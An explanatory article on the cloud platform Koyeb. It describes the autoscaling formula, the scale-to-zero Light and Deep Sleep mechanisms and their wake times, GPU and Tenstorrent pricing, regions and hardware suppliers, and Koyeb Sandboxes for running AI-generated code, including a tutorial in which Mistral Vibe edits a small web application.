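A fixed number of instances suits an application only if its traffic is steady. An online shop that runs enough instances for its busiest hour pays for most of them to sit idle at night. If it runs fewer, pages may load slowly or return errors at the peak. Koyeb's customers had to adjust the number by hand until February 2024, when the company released automatic scaling in public preview. Automatic scaling and new regions were the features customers had requested most. Koyeb made automatic scaling generally available that June.

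### How Koyeb calculated the number of instances

At first, developers could set targets only for processor use, memory use and requests per second. Koyeb's *Autoscaling GA* (2024) introduced two more measurements that customers had asked for: the number of open connections per instance and the 95th-percentile response time, which is the time within which the application answers 95% of its requests. Koyeb averaged each measurement over the application's instances in one region and scaled each region separately, so a surge in Singapore did not add instances in San Francisco.

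Koyeb's *The engineering behind autoscaling with HashiCorp's Nomad on a global serverless platform* (2024) describes how this worked. Koyeb added Nomad Autoscaler, a companion program to Nomad that regularly fetched the latest measurements from Prometheus, a monitoring database. Processor use was the processor time the application was using divided by the amount the customer had paid for. An instance with two virtual cores, one fully busy and the other 20% busy, came out at 60%.

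The autoscaler then turned the measurement into a number of instances. HashiCorp's *Target Value Strategy Plugin* gives the formula:

new number = current number × measured value ÷ target

Suppose ten instances are using 80% of their memory on average and the target is 70%. Ten times 80 divided by 70 is 11.4, so the autoscaler rounds up and adds two instances. By default it ignores differences of less than 1% from the target. (One sentence in Koyeb's engineering post has this backwards, with instances being added when use is below the target.)

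Koyeb applied this formula to processor and memory use. For requests per second, its database query calculated the number of instances and the autoscaler passed the result to Nomad. If a customer set several targets, Koyeb calculated the number of instances needed for each and used the largest. An application that needed four instances to meet its processor target and six to meet its memory target got six.

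Nomad then started or stopped instances to match. Koyeb kept the container image from the original deployment, so it could add an instance without rebuilding the application. It copied the image to a server, started it and directed traffic to it. Koyeb said this took less than a minute and often a few seconds.

Koyeb added instances all at once but removed them one at a time, and it waited about a minute after each change before making another. If processor use on ten instances suddenly fell from 100% to 10%, the formula alone would remove most of them immediately, and the few remaining could be overwhelmed if traffic returned. Nomad Autoscaler had no setting to limit the size of a change, so Koyeb wrote one and offered it to HashiCorp. HashiCorp's *Releases* lists settings of this kind in version 0.4.2, from 20 February 2024.

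### A surge and its end

*Global Autoscaling in Public Preview*, a post by Koyeb's Alisdair Broshar, gives the example of an application in Frankfurt that can run between one and ten instances, with a target of 10 requests per second per instance. Koyeb checks the application every 15 seconds.

| Total requests per second | Instances running | Requests per instance | Calculation | Instances needed |
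|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 × 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 | 1 (the minimum) |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 1 × 30 ÷ 10 = 3 | 3 |
| 90 | 3 | 30 | 3 × 30 ÷ 10 = 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.11 | 9 × 1.11 ÷ 10 = 1 | 1 |

When traffic reaches 30 requests per second, Koyeb starts two more instances, and at 90 it starts another six. When traffic falls back to 10, the application needs only one of its nine instances, and Koyeb removes the other eight at a rate of one a minute. From the first removal to the last, the customer pays for 28 minutes of unneeded instance time. That costs less than a cent with Koyeb's small instances, but about $1.17 with H100 GPUs at $2.50 an hour.

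Koyeb later made the system slower to react. According to its documentation page *Autoscaling*, the system averages processor use and requests over the previous five minutes so that a brief spike doesn't add instances. It still checks open connections every 15 seconds and acts on high memory use immediately. A site with sudden surges, such as one selling concert tickets, would probably do better with a target for connections than one for requests.

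HashiCorp warns that the formula relies on the measurement roughly halving when the number of instances doubles. This is usually true for requests but much less reliable for response time. If an application is slow because its database is overloaded, extra instances will not make it faster and may put more load on the database. The autoscaler could then keep adding instances until it reaches the customer's maximum. Memory can cause a similar problem after a surge, because some programs keep memory they no longer need. Koyeb advised customers to write applications that release it, or to choose a larger instance rather than add more.

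The maximum number of instances also limited the bill. Before a deployment, Koyeb showed the customer the lowest and highest possible monthly cost. In its example, an application with one to three large instances in each of three regions cost between $128 and $385 a month.

Koyeb's default health check tested only whether an instance accepted a connection, which some applications do before they have finished loading. When Koyeb added instances during a surge in traffic, it could therefore send visitors to ones that weren't ready. Koyeb recommended a stricter check, which sent the application a web request and waited for a successful response.

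Autoscaling can respond to a surge only after it has begun. In May 2024, Koyeb listed scheduled scaling as a future idea for applications used mainly during business hours. In February 2026, Koyeb's *Changelog #111* announced the gradual rollout of manual scaling, which lets customers set the number of instances themselves or through a program. A shop could use this to add instances an hour before a sale.

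### Scale-to-zero and Deep Sleep

Autoscaling originally left at least one instance running. Scale-to-zero, which Koyeb added in December 2024, removes the last one as well. If a customer had set the minimum to zero, Koyeb stopped the application once three conditions had held for five minutes:

- no traffic arrived from the internet
- no visitor had a connection open, such as one for a live chat
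- the developer had not deployed a new version

Customers on paid plans could choose a longer period. None of the conditions covers background work, so a program that spends an hour on a calculation without receiving any requests would seem idle.

Koyeb suggested scale-to-zero for rarely used AI models, for copies of an application that developers use for testing, and for companies that give each customer a separate instance. A company with 1,000 customers, each active for two hours a day, would pay about $890 a month for small instances, compared with about $10,700 if the instances ran all the time.

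Koyeb called the first version Deep Sleep. It shut down the virtual machine completely and created a new one when the next request arrived, which took one to five seconds on both ordinary and GPU instances. Koyeb described this as the time until the application could respond, but its original announcement said it was only the time to create the virtual machine. An application that then took 20 seconds to load would keep its visitor waiting much longer. Koyeb's documentation recommends a longer idle period for applications that are slow to start, including some AI models.

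Scale-to-zero also worked only for applications open to the internet, and a request using HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol, could not wake a sleeping application. The HTTP/2 restriction probably applied to the connection between Koyeb's network and the application, since browsers use HTTP/2 all the time. Until early 2026, according to Koyeb, a bug also put some applications to sleep immediately after deployment.

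### How Light Sleep worked

When Koyeb released Deep Sleep, it promised to cut the delay to a few hundred milliseconds "in a couple of weeks", but this took eight months. Koyeb's *Avoid Cold Starts With Scale-to-Zero Light Sleep* (2025) announced the faster method on 20 August 2025, for instances without GPUs. Koyeb was still working on a GPU version, which would also have to save the contents of the GPU's memory.

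Light Sleep saves time by keeping a snapshot, a copy of the virtual machine's memory and other state. The application continues from where it stopped, with its libraries loaded and its settings read. Koyeb explained the process in an engineering post a week later:

1. **Counting packets.** Data travels over a network in small pieces called packets. On every server, Koyeb ran an eBPF program in the kernel that counted the packets arriving for each instance.
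2. **Ignoring health checks.** Koyeb's regular health checks are network traffic too, and would have kept every application awake forever. Koyeb therefore had the kernel put a mark on their packets, and the eBPF program left marked packets out of the count.
3. **Saving the virtual machine.** A second program, the scale-to-zero agent, watched the counts. When an instance had received no packets for the whole idle period, the agent paused its virtual machine, saved the snapshot to the server's disk and recorded the instance as asleep.
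4. **Answering health checks.** A paused application cannot answer a health check, and Nomad would have taken the silence for a failure and restarted the application. The eBPF program therefore redirected the checks to a tiny web server inside the agent, which always replied that all was well.
5. **Waking up.** When an unmarked packet arrived for a sleeping instance, the eBPF program alerted the agent. The agent restored the virtual machine from the snapshot and recorded it as running.

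After a further period without traffic, Koyeb moved an instance from Light Sleep to Deep Sleep, and the next visitor waited longer.

The always-positive health check kept Nomad from restarting a sleeping application, but Koyeb could not use it to tell whether the application would wake properly. Koyeb's posts do not describe what happened if a snapshot failed to load.

Koyeb had two main problems with snapshots. The first was a bug that kept Cloud Hypervisor from reconnecting the shared file system, virtio-fs, to a restored virtual machine. Koyeb tried several workarounds, then stopped using virtio-fs without losing any of the platform's features.

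The second was the network. To get a restored virtual machine back online, Koyeb had to give Cloud Hypervisor access to network connections that were already open on the server. This took more than the one extra setting in the restore command that the documentation suggested, because Linux doesn't let one program give another an open connection just by sending its number, and the web interface Koyeb was using for the command couldn't transfer one. Koyeb's modified version of Kata Containers solved this by starting a small helper program that received the open connections and then restored the virtual machine.

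### Did applications really wake in 200 milliseconds?

Koyeb gave several figures for how quickly an application wakes from Light Sleep. The August 2025 announcement has both "around 200ms" and "sub-200ms", and *Changelog #98* gives less than 200 milliseconds. A few months later, *Serverless AI Infrastructure Going into 2026* gave 250 milliseconds as the fastest time. Koyeb did not say in any of them which application it tested or how much memory the application had. Memory could make a large difference. A drive that reads three gigabytes a second needs about 333 milliseconds to load the full gigabyte of memory in a small instance, though Koyeb may not have had to load all of it before the application could run.

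According to Koyeb, the packet that wakes a sleeping instance never reaches the application, because the virtual machine is still being restored. Koyeb relied on TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, in which the sender tries again if it gets no reply. It did not store the packet for later delivery.

The internet standard *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, Allman and colleagues, 2011) recommends that a sender wait one second before retrying a new connection. The earlier recommendation was three seconds, but in a large study a round trip took less than one second on more than 97.5% of connections. If the second attempt also fails, the wait doubles to two seconds, so the third goes out three seconds after the first. An application ready 200 milliseconds after the first attempt would therefore not receive the second for another 800 milliseconds.

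Koyeb's posts do not explain how the two figures can both be correct. The 200 milliseconds may be the time the application needs to become ready, not the time the visitor waits for an answer. This would fit Koyeb's definition of a cold start as the delay between receiving a request and the application "being ready to respond".

Koyeb could also have shortened the wait by setting its machines to resend the lost packet sooner. A visitor's connection ends at Koyeb's edge, so the lost packet comes from one of Koyeb's own machines. In its engineering post, Koyeb mentions no such change and says it left resending to the ordinary network software.

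The first explanation is therefore more likely, and the first visitor probably waited about a second. That is no better than Koyeb's best figure for Deep Sleep, though much better than its worst of five seconds. Koyeb's claim that waking was "imperceptible" is therefore doubtful, since most people notice a one-second delay. Later visitors were unaffected because the application was already awake.

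### What an idle application cost

Deep Sleep was free. Light Sleep was free during the public preview, after which Koyeb planned to charge 15% of the normal price for a sleeping instance. Koyeb gave no reason for the charge. It may be because a snapshot takes up disk space, or because Nomad still counted the sleeping instance as running on its server, so Koyeb probably had to reserve some capacity there for when it woke up.

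Take an application that is busy for two hours a day. At the planned price, the customer would pay for the two busy hours in full and for 15% of the other 22, or 2 + 0.15 × 22 = 5.3 hours. For a small instance, a month of 31 days works out as follows:

| Setting | Paid hours a day | Cost a month | Delay for the first visitor, according to Koyeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 24 | $10.71 | None |
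| Light Sleep at the planned price | 5.3 | $2.37 | About 200 milliseconds |
| Light Sleep during the preview | 2 | $0.89 | About 200 milliseconds |
| Deep Sleep | 2 | $0.89 | 1 to 5 seconds |

The planned price apparently never took effect. In August 2026, a year after the launch, Koyeb still described Light Sleep in its documentation as a free public preview. It said it would charge for the feature later but no longer gave a price.

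The real cost would depend on when visitors came, because Koyeb charged the full price for the five minutes before an instance went to sleep. If the two busy hours were split into 12 bursts of ten minutes, these waits would add an hour a day, bringing the paid time with Deep Sleep to three hours. A site visited every four minutes, whether by a person or a search engine's crawler, would never sleep and would cost the full $10.71.

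The figure of 5.3 hours also applies only if the application spends the whole quiet period in Light Sleep. Koyeb moved instances to Deep Sleep after at most 65 minutes on its cheapest plan and at most 12 hours on its Scale plan. If the two busy hours were consecutive, a customer on the Scale plan would pay for about 3.8 hours a day, but the first visitor the next day would wait longer while the application woke from Deep Sleep.

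### Wake times at Laravel Cloud and Unikraft

Other companies have published shorter and longer wake times than Koyeb's, but these figures measure different things. Laravel Cloud hosts websites built with Laravel, a popular toolkit for the PHP programming language. Unikraft is a cloud company that grew out of academic research on unikernels, virtual machines containing one application and only the parts of an operating system it needs.

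| Service | Published time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koyeb, Deep Sleep | 1 to 5 seconds | Creating a new virtual machine |
| Koyeb, Light Sleep | About 200 milliseconds, later 250 at best | Restoring a virtual machine, probably until the application is ready |
| Laravel Cloud | Under 500 milliseconds | Waking an application together with its database and cache |
| Unikraft, 2024 | 21 milliseconds | Booting a small web server, before it answers any request |
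| Unikraft, with a snapshot | Tens of milliseconds | Restoring an application that had already started |
| Unikraft, 2026 demonstration | About 10 milliseconds | Booting a virtual machine and answering a request |

Laravel Cloud's earlier version resembled Deep Sleep. It removed an idle application from its servers and took about ten seconds to start it again. The newer version saves the application's memory to disk, as Light Sleep does, but it copies the programs running in a container rather than a whole virtual machine. Laravel says the application, its database and its cache together wake in under 500 milliseconds. Koyeb's figure covers only the application, so a Koyeb customer whose database was also asleep would wait longer.

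Unikraft's *Millisecond Scale-to-Zero and the Quest to Never Pay for Idle Again* (2024) reports that NGINX, a web server that starts very quickly, booted in 21 milliseconds with only 128 megabytes of memory. Many applications spend seconds loading after the virtual machine has booted, so the result doesn't show how quickly they would start. Unikraft says it can wake an application from a snapshot in tens of milliseconds, even if the application originally took seconds or minutes to start, provided that the rest of the cloud platform is fast enough. This figure is a fairer comparison with Light Sleep.

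The demonstration is the only one of these results that an outside publication reported. According to InfoQ (2026), a sleeping application answered a request in about ten milliseconds during a conference talk by Unikraft's Felipe Huici. Huici said Unikraft could keep more than a million sleeping virtual machines on ordinary server hardware. Unikraft prepared the demonstration itself, so it is weak evidence of how customers' applications behave, but it does measure the time to an answer, which Koyeb's figures probably do not.

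Both rivals also avoid losing the packet. Unikraft's load balancer, the program that distributes incoming requests, holds the request until the virtual machine is running, then passes it on. Laravel queues requests that arrive while an application is waking. If the saved copy fails to load, Laravel starts the application from scratch, so the visitor waits longer but gets no error.

Unikraft can also put applications to sleep sooner. In its 2024 example, an instance went to sleep after half a second without traffic, compared with Koyeb's minimum of five minutes. The site with one visitor every four minutes would never sleep on Koyeb but could be asleep nearly all day on Unikraft.

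## GPUs, other AI chips and data centres

A language model is a file of numbers called parameters, often billions of them, and it uses nearly all of them to calculate each word or part of a word it writes. A GPU does this arithmetic in parallel on thousands of cores, which are simpler than the few hundred at most in an ordinary server processor. The Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, which Koyeb offered from January 2026, has 24,064 cores. A GPU also has its own memory, which feeds numbers to the cores much faster than a server's main memory could.

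The size of that memory limits which models fit, and its speed limits how fast they generate text. A model with seven billion parameters, commonly stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, and the GPU has to read all of it to generate each token (a short piece of text). Nvidia's L4 reads 300 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 21 tokens a second for a single user. The A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, which raises the limit to about 143 tokens. Either GPU can generate more in total by answering several users at once, because it can use each reading of the model for all of them.

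A rented GPU costs as much when idle as when busy. At Koyeb's price of $2.50 an hour, an H100 left running for a 31-day month cost $1,860. Serverless customers avoid some of this cost by giving the GPU back when nobody is using it. Customers who reserve a GPU by the month pay for every hour, usually at a lower rate. Koyeb sold GPUs both ways, and its *Pricing for intensive infrastructure* lists discounts of up to 50% for long-term reservations.

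### The chips and their prices

Koyeb opened its GPU service to selected users on 30 April 2024. Koyeb's *Serverless GPUs in Private Preview* (2024) lists four Nvidia chips, from the RTX 4000 SFF Ada at $0.50 an hour to the L40S at $2. The public preview followed on 18 June. Koyeb's *Serverless GPUs Public Preview* (2024) adds the more powerful A100 and H100 and omits the V100, an older 16-gigabyte chip that had cost $0.85 an hour.

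Each instance came with a whole GPU and a fixed number of processor cores and amount of main memory. An H100 instance, for example, had 15 virtual cores and 180 gigabytes of main memory. Koyeb's standard demonstration used a single command to start Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, on an L4 in less than 60 seconds. That time did not include downloading a model, which the customer did afterward.

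At first, customers had to pause idle GPUs by hand. In June 2024 Koyeb said it would focus on scale-to-zero, which pauses them automatically, "in the coming weeks", but it did not release the feature until 11 December. The next day, in *Serverless GPUs*, it cut the prices of three chips. It announced a second round of cuts, this time including the H100, on 13 November 2025 (Koyeb, 2025). In January 2026, in another post titled *Serverless GPUs*, it added three newer chips.

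| Nvidia chip | Memory | Price per hour in June 2024 | December 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4000 SFF Ada | 20 GB | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| L4 | 24 GB | $1.00 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | Not offered | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| L40S | 48 GB | $2.00 | $1.55 | $1.20 |
| A100 | 80 GB | $2.70 | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| H100 | 80 GB | $3.30 | $3.30 | $2.50 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB | Not offered | Not offered | $2.20 |
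| H200 | 141 GB | Not offered | Not offered | $3.00 |
| B200 | 180 GB | Not offered | Not offered | $5.50 |

The prices of the A100 and the L40S both fell by about 40% in 17 months. The H200 was good value for anyone with a large model, since it cost 20% more than the H100 but had 76% more memory. Customers could start using the H200 and the RTX Pro 6000 immediately, but Koyeb did not promise this for the B200. After the sale to Mistral was announced, Koyeb's *Pricing Calculator* still showed the January prices.

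Models too large for one GPU can be split across several. Koyeb sold instances with two, four or eight A100s, and later did the same with the H100 and H200. It suggested the A100 versions for models of up to 400 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model that size needs 800 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 in eight A100s, so the customer would have to compress it to about one byte per parameter. Eight H200s, at $24 an hour, have 1,128 gigabytes and could hold it uncompressed.

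### A model used for part of the day

Suppose a company runs a model on one H100 for its support staff, who use it for eight hours a day without a break. Koyeb stops an instance after it has been idle for five minutes, so the company pays for eight hours and five minutes a day.

| Arrangement | Paid hours a day | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| Serverless, used in one eight-hour stretch | 8.1 | $626 |
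| Serverless, used in 48 bursts of ten minutes | 12 | $930 |
| Serverless, never stopped | 24 | $1,860 |
| Reserved, with the full 50% discount | 24 | $930 |

Reserving a GPU at the full discount is cheaper if it would otherwise run more than 12 hours a day, and at a 25% discount the threshold is 18 hours.

In the second row, the five-minute waits add four hours a day, which eliminates the saving over a reserved GPU. Each burst would also start with a delay while the model loads. The instance is already running during that delay, so the company would presumably pay for 48 loadings a day too.

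A reserved GPU is also more certain to be available. Koyeb wrote in January 2026 that it had just restocked the RTX A6000 to meet growing demand, which suggests popular chips could run short.

### Tenstorrent's chips

In February 2025 Koyeb began offering AI chips from Tenstorrent, an Nvidia competitor led by the chip designer Jim Keller. Tenstorrent's Wormhole processor consists of many small units called Tensix cores, connected by a network across the chip. Each core has its own arithmetic unit, a small store of fast memory and several tiny processors. Koyeb's *Tenstorrent Cloud Instances* (2025) says this design moves data unusually efficiently. Wormhole chips also have fast Ethernet connections, so several can work on one model.

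Koyeb rented out Tenstorrent's n300 card, singly or in groups of four. Each n300 card holds two Wormhole processors (RISC-V International, *Tenstorrent’s RISC-V-based Wormhole AI accelerators are available for pre-order today*, 2024).

| | One n300s card | Four n300s cards | One Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on the cards | 24 GB | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Peak 8-bit calculations per second | 466 trillion | 1,864 trillion | 1,513 trillion |
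| Virtual processor cores | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Main memory | 64 GB | 256 GB | 180 GB |

Four cards slightly exceed an H100 in peak performance. But peak performance is a poor guide to how fast a model will run, which also depends on memory speed and on how well the software uses the chip.

The software was the bigger difference for customers. Developers program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a system that Nvidia controls and does not fully publish, and much AI software depends on it. Code written directly for CUDA has to be adapted to run on Tenstorrent's chips. Tenstorrent's tools are open source. Developers use TT-Metalium to write low-level programs for jobs such as multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in an AI model. Koyeb's *Build AI models with Tenstorrent* describes TT-NN as a more convenient library for running machine-learning applications.

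All Things Open's *Open Source-powered and Developer-first AI Stack* (2025) argues for such chips. It summarises a talk by Koyeb's chief executive, Yann Léger, and Greg Wallace of the infrastructure provider NetActuate, and describes closed systems like Nvidia's as black boxes that keep engineers from fixing problems and improving performance. Koyeb and NetActuate had an interest in the argument, since they had worked together to put Tenstorrent's chips in the cloud.

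Customers could deploy their own containers on the cards or start a ready-made development environment and connect to it from the VS Code editor. From there they could try out AI models with Tenstorrent's TT-Studio program. Koyeb also advertised automatic scaling for live services, but its *Tenstorrent n300* recommends the card for experiments, academic research and benchmarking. Keller likewise presented cloud access as a way for developers to try the technology before buying it. Tenstorrent's ready-built workstations started at $12,000 in 2024.

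The service opened as a private preview, so customers had to ask for access. Koyeb called itself the only outside cloud company to offer Tenstorrent's chips, but that is no longer true. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale adds Tenstorrent Galaxy Blackhole to AI Innovation Cloud* reports that the American company Cirrascale offers a system built on Blackhole, the successor to Wormhole.

### Why Light Sleep did not cover GPUs

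Light Sleep, Koyeb's faster way of waking idle applications, saved a copy of a virtual machine's main memory. That copy left out the GPU's own memory, which holds most of a model running on a GPU. To wake such an application the same way, Koyeb would also have to copy the GPU's memory, release the GPU for other customers, and later restore everything to a GPU in the same state. Koyeb wrote in August 2025 that not all hardware supported this yet.

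The amount of data also slows loading. A drive that reads three gigabytes a second would need nearly five seconds to read the 14-gigabyte model and 27 seconds to read enough data to fill the memory of an H100. Keeping the copy in the server's main memory would be faster, but would use memory that Koyeb could otherwise sell.

GPU customers could therefore use only the slower Deep Sleep, after which the application had to load its model from scratch. Koyeb reported in its review of 2025 that services with GPUs now started twice as fast. The review does not mention GPU snapshots, and Koyeb appears not to have released them since.

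At least one competitor of Koyeb, the American serverless company Modal, introduced GPU memory snapshots as an early test feature in 2025. The snapshots relied on an Nvidia driver function that copies a program's GPU memory into main memory and back.

### Where the machines were

Koyeb opened regions in Frankfurt and Washington in December 2022. It had six regions by September 2023, when *The Global Container Runtime* announced San Francisco, Paris, Tokyo and Singapore in public preview. Singapore became generally available in February 2024, and Paris and Tokyo in September 2024. By then Koyeb reported 255 edge locations, up from 55 in 2021.

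In February 2026, SiliconANGLE put the number of Koyeb data centers at ten. A few months later, Koyeb's *Regions* listed six core regions: Frankfurt, Washington, Singapore, Tokyo, Paris and one run on Amazon's cloud, AWS. The other four were probably preview regions, which only paying customers could use. San Francisco was probably one of them, since it is not on the core list.

The AWS region, in northern Virginia, was for businesses that kept their data with Amazon. If an application runs at Koyeb and its database at AWS, every query travels between the two, and Amazon charges for data that leaves its network. Running both at AWS avoids most of that cost. Koyeb's *AWS Regions* (2024) introduced the option in June 2024 for selected customers, and Koyeb's *AWS Regions Public Preview* (2024) opened it to everyone in September.

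The aws-us-east-1 region cost twice as much as Koyeb's ordinary regions. A small instance cost $21.43 a month, and Koyeb passed Amazon's higher data charges on to customers. The region therefore made sense mainly for applications that exchanged a lot of data with Amazon's services. Koyeb later restricted it to the Scale plan or higher, according to a reply on its forum after MacLeod asked in *Is the aws-us-east-1 still available?* why the region was missing from the menu.

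In March 2025 Koyeb announced a partnership with Vultr, an American cloud company. According to Vultr (2025), it was supporting Koyeb's San Francisco region, and Koyeb could set up its software in any of Vultr's 32 regions if a customer asked, though it was not already running in all of them.

### Who owned the hardware

Koyeb rented much, and probably most, of its hardware. The best evidence is Koyeb's *Data Processing Agreement* (2021), a contract on the handling of personal data. It lists four suppliers of infrastructure for customers' applications: Equinix Metal, IBM Cloud, Scaleway and AWS. It also lists Google Cloud in Belgium for Koyeb's control plane.

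One sentence in the agreement seems to contradict this: Koyeb "owns and controls access to the infrastructure" used for customers' services. This could mean that Koyeb owned the machines, or only that it decided who could log in to them. The second reading fits better with the list of suppliers and with Koyeb's 2021 statement that it had decided against installing its own servers. In 2024 Koyeb also called its ordinary regions "our own infrastructure", but it was contrasting them with AWS, and the phrase fits rented servers under its control just as well.

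The agreement was still online in April 2026, but its list was out of date because it omitted Vultr. Koyeb does not appear to have disclosed who owned the GPUs it used, and it may have bought some itself.

Koyeb was a French company, but most of its infrastructure suppliers were American. Of the four that the agreement names for customers' applications, only Scaleway is European, and Google, which hosted the control plane, is also American. Customers could choose to run their applications in Frankfurt or Paris, and the agreement promised that their data would stay in the region they chose.

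For many customers, the location of the data would be enough. Location matters less to those who want to keep data out of reach of the American government, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets authorities demand data that American companies control even if it is stored abroad. Koyeb's agreement states that its server suppliers had no logical access to customers' data, meaning they could not log in and read it. That would make such a demand harder to carry out, but an American company would still have possession of the machines. Koyeb is therefore best described as a European cloud company that ran partly, and perhaps mostly, on American-owned infrastructure.

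## Sandboxes for AI agents and generated code

Language models write programs, and AI agents often run them. An agent is software that uses a language model to work through a task in steps, for instance by editing a file, running it and correcting the errors. Running this code on a developer's own computer is risky because a mistaken command could delete files and a malicious library could steal passwords. A sandbox is a separate, temporary environment for running such code.

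Koyeb ran sandboxes on the same platform as ordinary hosted applications, but customers used the two differently. A developer deploys a website once, usually knows what is in the code and expects it to stay up for months. A program creates a sandbox, often with no person involved, and deletes it and everything inside after minutes of use. The sandbox may run code that nobody has read, so the customer treats that code as untrusted. Many people have used a sandbox without knowing it. Koyeb's *Why You Should Run AI-Generated Code in a Sandbox* gives the example of online code generators that show a live preview of the result.

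### An early customer: Neon's app.build

Some customers ran AI-written code on Koyeb before it had a product designed for that. The best-documented example is the database company Neon, which launched an agent called app.build on 4 June 2025. A developer typed a description of a web application into a terminal, and the agent split the job into small tasks and checked the code for each, for example by compiling it and running tests (Gomes, *app.build*, 2025). The finished code went into the developer's GitHub account, and the application went online on Koyeb with its database at Neon.

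Koyeb hosted these applications. According to Koyeb's *app.build by Neon* (2025), each one ran in its own microVM and stopped when idle. They stayed available at a public address, so they were closer to ordinary hosted applications than to throwaway sandboxes.

Koyeb wrote that it was helping Neon launch "thousands of applications per day", but app.build's own team reported far fewer. In their paper *app.build*, Kniazev, Kravchenko and colleagues (2025) put the total at just over 3,000 applications by September, about three months after launch, or an average of roughly 33 a day. Koyeb may have been describing the capacity Neon wanted, or counting tests and repeat deployments. Neon later discontinued the hosted version of app.build, apparently by 1 October 2025, but left the source code online.

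### Controlling a sandbox from a program

Koyeb noticed that several teams had written similar software on top of its platform to run commands, manage files and open network ports. It turned these functions into a product, Koyeb Sandboxes, and released it in public preview on 19 November 2025. Koyeb said the teams it had worked with needed to start thousands of isolated applications a day at low cost, for both short and long jobs.

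Developers control a sandbox through a library that they add to their own program:

1. **Create it.** The program asks Koyeb for a sandbox and can name any container image to start from. Koyeb returns an identifier, which the program can use to reconnect if it loses contact.
2. **Add files.** The program can write files directly into the sandbox, upload them from elsewhere, and read or download them later.
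3. **Run commands.** The program receives whatever the command prints, plus a code showing whether it succeeded. It can also leave a command running in the background.
4. **Open a port.** A port is a numbered channel through which software receives network traffic. Opening one gives a web application in the sandbox a public address.
5. **Delete it.** Any files the program has not downloaded are lost.

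Koyeb's introductory example takes about a dozen lines of Python and does all of this except open a port. It starts a copy of Ubuntu Linux, writes a one-line script, runs it, prints "Hello from Python!" and deletes the sandbox.

Koyeb's default image contains a small server that carries out these instructions. According to the image's published code, *sandbox-container*, the server refuses any instruction that lacks a secret token. The server forwards outside traffic to only one port at a time, so showing two web applications at once requires a second sandbox or extra software.

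Sandbox prices started at $0.0036 an hour. At that rate, a thousand sandboxes that run for ten minutes each cost 60 cents in total.

### A coding agent inside a sandbox

On 26 February 2026, nine days after announcing its sale to Mistral, Koyeb (2026) published a tutorial on running Mistral's coding agent, Mistral Vibe, in a sandbox. The agent's task was to change a small web application to greet visitors by name.

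The developer runs a Python script on their own computer, and the script does the following:

1. It creates a sandbox from the default image, which already contains Mistral Vibe, and passes in the developer's Mistral API key. This is a secret code that lets software use Mistral's models and charge the developer's account.
2. It downloads the example application from GitHub into the sandbox and installs the libraries the application needs.
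3. It writes the request to a text file and hands it to Mistral Vibe. The request is to add a "name" setting to the home page, with a default greeting for visitors who don't give one.
4. Mistral Vibe edits the code. The script allows it up to five minutes.
5. The script starts the changed application, opens port 8000 and prints a public address.

The developer opens the address, adds a name to the end and checks the greeting. Stopping the script deletes the sandbox. Koyeb says the public address is ready less than a minute after the process starts.

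The tutorial's script never saves the new code, which stays in the sandbox until the script deletes it. To keep the change, a developer would have to download the file or send it to GitHub first. The script also turns off idle stopping, so if the developer's computer lost power, the sandbox would keep running and costing money until someone noticed.

Mistral's own cloud coding agent also gets a new sandbox for each session, according to Mistral AI's *Sandbox environment*.

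### What isolation protects

Koyeb's microVMs protected the server and its other customers. If Mistral Vibe ran a command that erased every file it could reach, the command would destroy only the contents of one sandbox. The developer's computer was also safe, because the agent never ran on it.

Anything the developer puts in the sandbox has no such protection. Agrawal (2026), a Cloudflare engineer, warns in the talk *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code?* that generated code runs with whatever privileges its user gives it. In Koyeb's tutorial, those privileges include use of the Mistral API key, which the script stores as an environment variable, a named value that programs in the sandbox can look up. ZenML, which makes software for running machine-learning projects, tells its users to assume that an agent can see any such variable in a Modal sandbox, and the same reasoning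 applies to Koyeb's.

If one of the libraries that the script installs is malicious, it could read the key and send it to a stranger, who could then use Mistral's models at the developer's expense. The library could do this from inside the microVM, using the internet connection that the sandbox needs to download the application and reach Mistral's models. Modal calls network access the riskiest thing to give untrusted code, and recommends blocking it by default and allowing only the connections a task requires.

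The tutorial does keep the developer's Koyeb token on the developer's own computer, outside the sandbox. Anyone who stole the token could create or delete things in the developer's Koyeb account.

Cloudflare can also keep the other kind of key out of the sandbox. When sandboxed code sends a request to an outside service, a program outside the sandbox can add the key on the way. Malicious code could still misuse the service while the sandbox is running, but it could not steal the key for later use. In January 2026, Koyeb (2026) listed careful handling of secrets and "minimal privileges" among the things that matter when running AI-generated code. Its tutorial the next month used the simpler method, as tutorials often do, and didn't include a warning about it.

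The public address adds another risk. Once a port is open, strangers can send requests to an application that a model wrote and nobody has checked. If the application has a security flaw, they may be able to get into the sandbox and read the key.

### Changes before and after the sale

Koyeb changed the product often in its first few months.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Early December 2025 | Faster starts, and support for Nano instances, the smallest size |
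| Mid-December 2025 | A library for JavaScript as well as Python |
| January 2026 | Automatic deletion |
| By 20 February 2026 | Programming languages and coding agents included in the default image |
| Week of the sale announcement, February 2026 | Control of sandboxes from the command line |
| Soon after the tutorial of 26 February 2026 | Faster network setup for new sandboxes |

Koyeb's *Changelog #106* called the reduction in start time "measurable" but gave no figure. Koyeb's *Changelog #108* (2026) announced automatic deletion, which deals with forgotten sandboxes. Customers can have Koyeb delete a sandbox a set time after its creation or after a set period asleep. Only the first option would help with a sandbox like the one in the tutorial, which never sleeps.

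The new default image saved time on every run. According to Koyeb's *Changelog #110*, the old image was a slimmed-down Ubuntu, and users had to download common tools each time. The new one came with languages such as Python, Go and Rust, and with four coding agents. Koyeb's *Default Sandbox Image* lists these as Mistral Vibe, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and OpenCode, so customers could use competitors' agents as easily as Mistral's own.

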